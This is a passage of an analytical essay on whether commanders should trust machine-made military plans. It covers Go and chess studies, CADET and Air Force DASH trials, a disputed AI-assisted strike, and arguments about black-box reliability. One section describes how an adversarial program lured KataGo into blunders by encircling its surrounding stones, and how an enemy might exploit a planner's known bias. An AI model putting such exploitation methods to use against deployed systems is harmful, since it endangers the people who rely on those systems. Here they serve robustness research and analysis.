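Move 37 is one move, and people picked it out because it was memorable. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked at more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download:

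quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's move 49 percent, the player scores 97. The researchers used only the first 60 moves of each game, because people seem to learn from AI mostly in the early stages of a game.

The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points, even though other moves had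 improved by 0.60. These differences are small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

The players might simply have memorized the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Quality rose even between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games had left all earlier games behind by move 21.
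- Players' replies improved even when their opponents had just departed from the computer's best line.
- Adding 600,000 computer moves to the historical record, so that copied moves would no longer count as novel, hardly changed the trend.

So the players probably learned something more general than a list of moves. But the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and other changes in training may have contributed. It also relies on one program, KataGo, to evaluate players who had learned from similar programs, though this is a less serious problem because KataGo is much stronger than they were.

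The benefits also seem to be unequal. According to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), Lee said in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players make better use of it.

These players had ways to find the reasons for a program's moves. A Go program displays its estimated win rates and the sequence of moves it predicts, and a player can try another move and see how the program's replies exploit it. After an hour of this, a player may understand why a move works, even without a written explanation. A commander who sees only "south, 74 percent" can't examine the predicted sequence or test alternatives.

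### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went further and tried to find ideas that only the machine had. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It has a neural network and a search tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same tree, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

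v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The dot product measures how strongly the pattern v is present, so the inequality requires v to be stronger in the preferred line at every step. Among the patterns that satisfy the inequality, the method picks one that uses few of the network's units. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

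The researchers kept one of these directions for teaching only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero hadn't already learned the idea but could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of them. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four ideas in three phases, with about four puzzles per idea in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody gave them a name or description for any idea.

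| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

An answer counted as correct if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the figure calculated from its counts is roughly 0.3. Even with the larger error, the improvement would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

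Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Seeing several strange solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, and the study had no control group that studied unrelated puzzles to rule this out. The researchers think such experienced players are less susceptible to this effect, but they can't say how much it mattered.

One of the puzzles shows what a reason can look like in chess. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste time, but several moves later it lets White give up its queen for two lesser pieces. If the pawn were still on its original square, that sacrifice would leave White lost. This is a direct reason not to play the natural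 move, and a strong player can check it on a board.

Other research suggests that some of what these programs learn will be harder to teach. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, although it trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play.

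### A blind spot in a superhuman player

KataGo, the program used to evaluate 71 years of professional Go, can be lured into serious blunders that would embarrass a competent human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. The second program doesn't play Go well, but by inducing these blunders it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

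In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround some of its stones, then gradually encircles those surrounding stones. KataGo fails to defend them until it is too late. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, so the weakness wasn't limited to one network. Human experts can also learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, played without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

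KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. Good players don't build such positions against each other, so the program could win almost every game without having to handle one. Its estimated win rates did not reveal the weakness either, because they came from the same network that misjudged the position. Shin and colleagues' results are probably unaffected, since professional openings rarely resemble the attack.

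Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Tom Tseng and others tested more defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions people had constructed for this training, repeatedly attacked and retrained it, and tried a different kind of network. Some defenses stopped the original attack, but new attackers beat every version, mostly with variations of that attack.

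This matters for military planning because a system might recommend good crossings for years and still have a flaw that an enemy can exploit deliberately. For example, an enemy who knows that the system favors marsh routes could leave one unguarded to lure vehicles onto it. The vehicles would then risk being ambushed as well as getting stuck in the mud.

### Why a brigade can't learn the way Go players did

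The experts in these stories judged the moves but didn't have to follow them. Lee was AlphaGo's opponent, and the commentators had nothing to lose if the move turned out to be a blunder. The only person who acted on AlphaGo's decisions was Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member who placed its stones on the board and had no authority to choose different moves. Players who later adopted the program's ideas had seen them win first, whereas a commander has to decide about the southern crossing before anyone knows the result.

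Go's rules are also fixed and, as Dean notes, deterministic, with a single reward at the end for winning or losing. AlphaGo therefore trained on exactly the game it played in Seoul, and nothing like the mud problem could arise. Hidden information and a long wait for the reward don't by themselves rule out superhuman play. Andrulis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents beat top players at Dota 2, where a player sees only part of the map and a match can involve up to 80,000 turns. But Dota 2 is also software that its designers can copy perfectly for training, which nobody can do for a riverbank or an enemy commander.

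Results in Go come quickly, and anyone can see them. Lee resigned on the same afternoon as move 37. In one week around New Year 2017, a later version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals, which settled most doubts about its strength. A brigade, though, might go a decade without making an opposed crossing. If it did make one, the outcome would depend on weather, luck and the quality of the troops as well as the plan, and both armies would have reasons to keep the details secret. Even a successful southern crossing wouldn't show that the northern one would have failed.

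A Go player can return to the position before move 37 and try every alternative against a strong opponent. DeepMind made this easier in December 2017 by releasing a teaching tool with AlphaGo's win rates for about 6,000 openings. This kind of replay helped players understand a move that came without an explanation. An army can replay a battle only in an exercise or a simulation. An exercise on real ground could expose the marsh, but it is slow and expensive, and friendly soldiers have to play the enemy. A simulation can be run thousands of times, but if the policy trained in that same simulation, every run will repeat the same mistake.

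Players could learn this way because losing a game of Go does little harm. They could test an odd move, lose and try again the next day. The low stakes also helped people find KataGo's faults. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they needed to find a way to beat it, and they then published the method so that others could work on a defense. An enemy that found a similar weakness in a planning system would have good reason to keep it secret until a battle in which it mattered.

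## Have officers accepted plans made by machines?

Officers have been grading, editing and occasionally using machine-made plans for about 25 years. Most of those plans closely resembled the ones officers write themselves.

### CADET's plans in disguise

In the early 2000s, Kott and colleagues tested CADET, the knowledge-based planner that expands a commander's sketch into hundreds of actions. They took five brigade-sized attacks from US Army exercises, for which staffs had filled in synchronization matrices by hand, and ran CADET on the same sketches. A retired Army officer then edited CADET's matrices, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

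The researchers made two versions of every matrix. They standardized the terms and corrected the spelling in each staff's plan to make it look machine-made, and added common spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations to each CADET plan to make it look human. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four plans each and never saw two from the same scenario. Nobody told them who or what had made the plans. A grade of 5 meant the typical quality of current Army practice.

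| Average grade | Human-looking | Machine-looking | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's plans | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET's plans | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues give exact averages for only two of the four sets. The averages for the other two are approximations based on the overall averages and the reported range of 3.9 to 5.0.

CADET and the staffs scored practically the same when their plans looked human-made, and the staffs scored about 0.6 higher when the plans looked machine-made. Kott and colleagues point out that CADET scored 4.4 and the staffs 3.9 when both kinds of plan kept their original look, but that comparison mixes the effect of the planner with the effect of the presentation. Tidying up the spelling and terminology of a staff's plan seems to have raised its grade by about a point, more than the difference between the human and machine planners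 in either style.

All of these differences could be due to chance, because there were only 36 reviews and individual grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. If about half the reviews were of CADET's plans, the true difference between CADET and the staffs could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points in the staffs' favor to 1.1 in CADET's. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. This is consistent with the plans being about equally good, but the test was too small to rule out a fairly large difference.

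The time saved is much clearer. Observers of similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would need three or four hours for each plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET's version took less than 2 minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of editing, or 0.4 person-hours. That is one-fortieth of the work, not counting the time needed to enter the sketch into the computer.

Some judges strongly disliked CADET's large, detailed matrices. Their comments suggest that they pictured staff officers wasting hours on unnecessary detail, which is good evidence that disguising the plans as human work succeeded. The test therefore measured whether officers thought the plans were good, not whether they would accept a plan they knew came from a machine.

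### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

Rasch and colleagues ran an earlier trial of CADET in fiscal year 2000. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service spent three days at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, using a set of planning tools built around it. The researchers trained them for four hours and split them into two groups of four. On the second day, one group planned an operation by hand and the other used the software. The groups swapped methods on the third day, with a new scenario.

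Each group had to produce three COAs and a detailed matrix for the one it liked best. The officers using the software edited only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in CADET's matrix. The estimated losses and the time needed to complete the mission were roughly the same across the groups' plans.

Rasch and colleagues interpret the small number of edits as agreement with most of the plan. They may be right, but they also report that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though the officers had used its format for years. An officer who can't follow an entry may leave it unchanged. The researchers suspect that a matrix works mainly as shorthand for one's own thinking and is much less useful for presenting someone else's reasoning. If so, a machine could fill in the Army's standard form correctly and still not give the staff a usable account of the plan.

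Some officers had feared that the software would make plans unimaginative or predictable. Rasch and colleagues found no sign of this, which is unsurprising because the officers drew the COAs themselves. The researchers say the trial was too small to produce statistically valid results.

### A planner adjusted to agree with officers

CADET's plans were acceptable partly because its designers had fitted its loss predictions to officers' judgment. They started with a method published by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, but its results didn't match what users expected. According to Ground and colleagues, the designers then asked panels of serving and retired officers for estimates and changed the equations to match.

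This probably made the plans easier to accept. The grades can't show whether it also made them more accurate, which depends on whether the officers or Dupuy's equations had been closer to the truth. If officers generally underestimate artillery losses at river crossings, a planner adjusted this way will underestimate them too, and a panel of officers will find its estimates realistic.

CADET's schedules could occasionally reveal something its users had missed. People planning drone flights tended to forget the time a drone spends on refuelling and maintenance, so they overestimated how long it could watch a target. CADET included this time. If a drone can watch for three hours but needs another three to return, refuel and fly back, continuous coverage takes at least two drones. An officer might find the result surprising but could check it by hand.

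CADET also let users expand a plan about ten tasks at a time and make changes along the way. Kott and colleagues say that users typically did this only a few times, until they were familiar with the system and confident in its conclusions, and then let it produce the whole plan at once. This suggests that officers want to see a planner's working mostly while they are deciding whether to trust it. It could also mean that they stop checking after a few good plans, in which case a planner that is usually right could make a serious mistake unnoticed.

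### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The US Air Force ran a newer series of tests in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each test, software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The Air Force then compared the results with those of people working without AI.

| | People alone | AI tools | Reported quality of the AI's plans |
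|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | – | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but with subtle errors |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

The task in DASH-2 was to choose the best available weapon against each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helps lead the project, was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." Both accounts could be true if people also produced many flawed plans, as they did in DASH-3.

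The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example Claude gave of an error. A tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. This is similar to the brigade's mud problem. Someone who knows the weapon would catch the mistake quickly, but a less experienced person might not.

The number of plans makes such mistakes harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. According to the Department of War, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 percent to over 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. Even at 90 percent there would be 600, and nobody could read all 6,000 in time to find them. A staff would need the software to pick out a few plans, and so would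 depend on how it ranked them.

### Why 97 percent doesn't mean twice as good

The result of DASH-3, held in September 2025, was much more favorable to the machines. Six company teams and one Air Force team tested tools with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

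Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also worked under time pressure with about 20 pages of new material, much of which they forgot or misremembered.

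Their data was also unfamiliar, because real performance figures for weapons are classified and the experiment used unclassified approximations. Everyone received the same documents, but the company behind the 97 percent result reworked them for its software by standardizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

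The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. The average tool presumably did worse, and it would be fairer to compare the winner with the best human team. Unlike Kott and colleagues, neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

DASH-3 was also a weak test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of error seen in DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore have scored 97 percent while still failing to account for how clouds affect infrared sensors.

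The result is important despite these caveats, because the best tool processed many unfamiliar documents and produced usable plans in under a minute. A staff facing an unfamiliar problem would probably do better with it. A brigade planning a river crossing is in a different position, because its officers have trained for river crossings and have opinions about them.

The published accounts cover the quality of machine-made plans more than whether officers accepted them. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was skeptical at first. Henley quotes her as saying that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She valued them as a starting point she could improve. This is a sensible way to use a plan when an officer can see and correct its faults. But the accounts omit how often participants accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one, so readers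 can't tell from them whether that trust was well calibrated.

The Air Force continued these experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better cooperation between people and machines in a battle-management experiment. Henley (2026) describes another two-week DASH in which a member of the Space Force led a crew of battle managers working with software developers. In her summary, she mentions faster decisions but gives no figures for plan quality.

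### What officers say and what they do

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges about AI-enabled military technology. He found that their trust varied with the technology's purpose, the degree of human supervision, its expected effectiveness and the rules governing it. These officers are more like the brigade's commander than the cadets and members of the public who identified aircraft with an AI's help. But they judged only descriptions of technology, and an officer who approves of a well-supervised system in a survey might still refuse to send tanks into a marsh on its advice.

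In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh had policymakers and experts work through a simulated crisis over Taiwan and consider how AI might affect their advice. One conclusion was that AI could slow decisions by giving people more information to consider. The participants were advising on national strategy, not commanding troops, but a brigade headquarters could face a similar delay. If its staff received ten plans in eight seconds and spent two minutes checking each, the checking would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes that people in DASH-2 needed to write three plans themselves.

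Planners have also found uses for AI that don't require accepting its plans. In 2023, Benjamin Jensen and Dan Tadross described a trial in which a planning team from the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting worked with a language model called Hermes. The planners mostly used it to ask questions about the adversary and to develop their own ideas. Tadross worked for Scale AI, the company that supplied the model, so he had an interest in the outcome. Still, headquarters could plausibly start using language models this way. The staff still chooses the plan, and a wrong answer about the enemy's road network does less damage if an intelligence officer checks it before anyone plans around it.

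People may use AI more or less than their attitudes toward it would suggest. A War Zone article describes a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article also cites a senior Pentagon official who said in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 of the department's roughly 3 million personnel used AI in their work. That figure is probably out of date. By September 2026, the Air Force was planning around AI agents, and Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them.

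Officers may change their habits faster in war than in training. In May 2026, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. He added that necessity had pushed the service to apply available machine-learning tools in combat (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Such praise is useful evidence that a force is willing to use a tool, but weaker evidence that the tool prevented losses, because nobody can fly the same missions again without it.

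### The school in Minab

The most serious allegation that officers had relied on AI too much also came from the war against Iran, which began with US and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the US software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

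US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *The Next Web* reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

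The public record therefore doesn't show whether a machine proposed the school as a target, whether it gave any reasons, or how carefully anyone checked them. The three alleged causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, a human analyst using the same file might have made the same mistake. A faithful explanation would have helped only if it showed how old the information was and someone had time to look for something newer. If people ignored warnings, they had the information they needed but mishandled it. Over-reliance would mean someone accepted a recommendation they had good reason to question.

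The pace makes over-reliance plausible. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people work on targets at once, and they may have reviewed some long before the war, so 86 seconds isn't how long anyone spent on each one. But a force that strikes so quickly has little time to reconsider old information.

Some retired officers still see a place for AI in this work. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favors using it in target selection because it can process large amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished between AI that supports a decision to strike and AI that controls it. The difference matters for law and policy, but it is hard to apply to an officer who approves every recommendation, because the AI formally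 only supports the decision even though the officer contributes very little to it.

### A better plan that looks worse

Approving a target is also different from choosing a plan that the whole staff considers inferior, and none of these trials tested the latter. CADET left the choice of crossing site to the commander. The DASH tools had more freedom, but the reported errors were details that an expert could recognize. Few participants in DASH-3 would have had a settled view on the problems they faced, and a machine's plan is much easier to accept when you don't have your own.

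So there is reasonable evidence that officers will accept machine-made plans they can recognize, check and edit. It doesn't follow that they would accept the southern crossing, or that they would be wrong to refuse it.

An army could study this directly by giving experienced staffs a series of river crossings in which the system recommends the site that officers rank last. In half of them, the recommendation would be right because enemy artillery covers the better-looking site. In the other half, it would be wrong because the simulator left out mud at the recommended site. Some staffs would see only a predicted success rate, and others would also see reasons or a record of the system's results at earlier crossings. Researchers could then count how often each group accepted the good recommendations and the bad ones.

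Making the good recommendations surprising would be the hard part. If the officers could work out from the briefing where the artillery was, they would no longer rank the southern site last. If nothing in the briefing pointed to it, they could tell the good recommendations from the bad ones only by trusting the system or sending a drone to look.

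## Should a commander accept a strong recommendation that nobody can explain?

Suppose a brigade's staff gives its plan for a northern crossing a 60 percent chance of success and can defend every step. The planning system gives a southern crossing about 75 percent, and nobody can find out why. A commander who rejects the southern plan for lack of an explanation may deny the soldiers a real advantage, but accepting it means sending them into a marsh on the basis of an unexplained estimate.

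### Doctors who don't know why a drug works

Doctors have faced this kind of choice for much longer than commanders. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that they work.

Doctors have harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Some medical ethicists conclude that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate system because doctors can follow its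 reasoning will miss diagnoses it could have made.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's, meaning they should do so unless something else outweighs it. A commander could have a similar obligation to soldiers, who can't refuse the operation and would probably prefer a better chance of surviving it to a better explanation of the plan.

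The comparison with medicine is reasonable, because officers' theories of battle are probably closer to medicine than to bridge engineering, but the argument applies only to systems whose accuracy someone has already established. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to thousands of patients and comparing them with thousands who have the same disease and didn't get it. No army has published comparable evidence for a system that plans river crossings.

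### Trusting the process behind the answer

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Doctors could therefore trust a chemotherapy dose without knowing how the program calculated it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program:

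- comparisons of its output with known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result depends on some oversimplification in the model
- its history of successes and failures
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation doesn't solve the problem of opacity, because the program that produces it may be just as opaque as the one it explains. This is a good reason not to take an explanation on faith, but the staff can still use one that they can check with a drone.

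Their theory is about belief, and they don't think a justified belief is enough to justify acting. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, 2021) find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear." Two commanders could likewise both believe the 75 percent figure and choose different sites because one of them cares more about what happens if the plan fails.

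A high score can also be the wrong kind of evidence. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 ID photos. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that however accurately the network sorts photos, its output doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. Similarly, winning nearly every simulated battle shows only that a policy performs well in the simulator.

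### Handlers and their dogs

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system and fix its faults, while people who use it in combat need to predict what it will do. He compares these users to the handler of a military dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and give systems to people who barely know them.

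This is persuasive for a drone that the same soldier uses every day, but less so for planning. A handler sees a dog react thousands of times and usually finds out within seconds whether it was right, while a brigade commander might see only a few recommended crossings in a career. A commander who could predict that the system will choose the south also still wouldn't know whether the south is safe.

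Wood's main example of failure is the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner, which he attributes to poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues instead blame the crew for rejecting a system that was right. Neither Wood nor Kahn and colleagues identify the system's inability to explain itself as the main problem.

### Grant's plan and Sherman's doubts

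In 1863, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided to march his army deep into enemy territory without secure supply lines and attack Vicksburg, Mississippi, from the rear. The plan succeeded in taking the city, although his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman had expected a disaster.

Hill and Blair (2025) think in *Alien Oracles* that AI will put many commanders in Sherman's position. They argue that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder it will be to understand, so the best recommendations will often be the least explainable. Commanders will then have to act on advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice. The essay proposes cross-checks between independently built systems as a substitute for explanations.

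Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, replies that Grant may simply have been gambling under political pressure, and that neither general had an independent way to judge the plan's chances. People also remember Vicksburg because the plan worked. In January 1944, the American general Mark Clark ordered a division to cross the Rapido River in Italy, partly to draw German troops away from a landing at Anzio. The division's commander, Fred Walker, wrote in his diary that he didn't see how the crossing could succeed. The ground near the river was soft and wet, the crossing failed, and the division lost about 1,700 men in two days.

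Sherman also knew Grant well, and he was following an order. The brigade's commander would be giving the order, as Grant did, but unlike Grant would not know the reasons for it.

A plan that is hard to understand may not be good, even if the best plans share that trait. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations and is right 90 times. In 80 of those cases the staff would have chosen the same site, and in the other ten they would have missed the right one. Of the ten wrong recommendations, nine are for sites the staff had rejected. The staff therefore disagrees with the system 19 times, and the system is right in ten of those cases, or 53 percent. A system that is right 90 percent of the time overall can be right only about half the time when every officer disagrees with it, and the commander needs the second figure for the southern crossing.

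### Could a readable planner do as well?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should build models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones, because readable models are often just as accurate. Her best evidence comes from problems with a few meaningful inputs. For example, a short list of rules based mainly on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used by American courts.

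Rudin also showed that an added explanation may convey little. In her example, which Wood describes, an image classifier analyzed a picture of a dog. One heat map highlighted the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and another the evidence that it was a flute, but the two maps looked almost the same.

Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. It is unclear whether this would be true in military planning. Nobody has written a short list of rules that plays Go as well as the best neural networks, and a battle, like Go, involves long sequences of moves against an opponent. But officers graded the work of CADET, a rule-based planner, about as highly as that of human staffs. An army could reasonably require a vendor to show how much better its opaque planner is than the best readable one. If the readable planner wins 73 percent of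 test battles and the opaque one wins 75 percent, the army should probably buy the readable one.

### What 30 clean trials can show

Reliabilism needs a track record, and a short one proves surprisingly little. Suppose the system has recommended *n* crossings in independent trials and none has ended in disaster. If the true chance of disaster is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that still gives a 5 percent chance of a clean record satisfies

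(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* trials without a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of disaster is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean trials, the chance of disaster could still be about 10 percent. It takes about 300 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 percent. A single disaster in *n* trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

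Checking the 75 percent figure also takes many trials. If crossings recommended by the system succeeded 24 times out of 32, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 58 to 87 percent. That range includes 60 percent, so the system might be no better than the staff's own 60 percent plan.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real operation. If an army ran 300 trials at ten river sites, 30 at each, and the result depended mostly on the site, it would have little more evidence than ten trials provide, and the bound would be about 26 percent. Simulated trials also can't measure the effect of conditions the simulator leaves out, such as mud, however many are run.

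Durán borrows a definition in which a reliable instrument usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases." For the commander, choosing that range is the hard part. If 300 trials cover all kinds of rivers but only 12 of them involve soft ground, the relevant bound for the southern site is about 22 percent, not 1 percent. Narrowing the range further, to soft ground at night under artillery fire, might leave no trials.

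A system's good record against an enemy who knew nothing about it may not last once the enemy has studied the system. KataGo, a Go program, had an excellent record until someone trained another program to beat it. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, says that testing practices are falling behind the technology, and calls for tests in battlefield conditions that were not part of a system's training. Such tests would be more informative than a larger number of tests in familiar conditions.

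Pfaff makes a broader objection to reliabilism. When a program identifies a tank, someone can check its answer against the sensor data. When it recommends a plan, nobody can know in advance whether the plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the recommendation was good, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

The objection holds for single plans, but some predictions about the future can be checked. Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance of rain, because they make thousands of similar forecasts and face no opponent trying to deceive them. A brigade makes far fewer similar plans, and its enemy does try to deceive it. So the objection is strong for river crossings in war and weaker for decisions that armies make every day, such as routing supply trucks.

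Pfaff doesn't conclude that commanders need a complete explanation. They already use tools they don't fully understand, and trust them because other people calibrate and check them. He would judge the whole arrangement of people and machines by how well it fits its environment. One measure he draws on is "cognitive resonance," or how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. The southern crossing would score badly on that measure even if it were the better plan.

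### A 60 percent plan against a 75 percent plan

If success is all that matters and both figures are right, the commander should cross in the south. A small chance that the 75 percent is wrong doesn't change this. Suppose a hidden fault, such as the missing mud, would cut the southern plan's chance of success to 10 percent. The northern plan would be the better choice only if the probability of that fault were above about 23 percent.

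But a crossing can fail in different ways. Suppose the commander values success at 100 points and an ordinary failure, in which the brigade pulls back and tries again, at −50. A disaster, with the brigade stuck in the marsh under fire, is worth −500. If both figures are right and neither plan risks a disaster, the expected values are:

- North: 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 50 = 40
- South: 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 50 = 62.5

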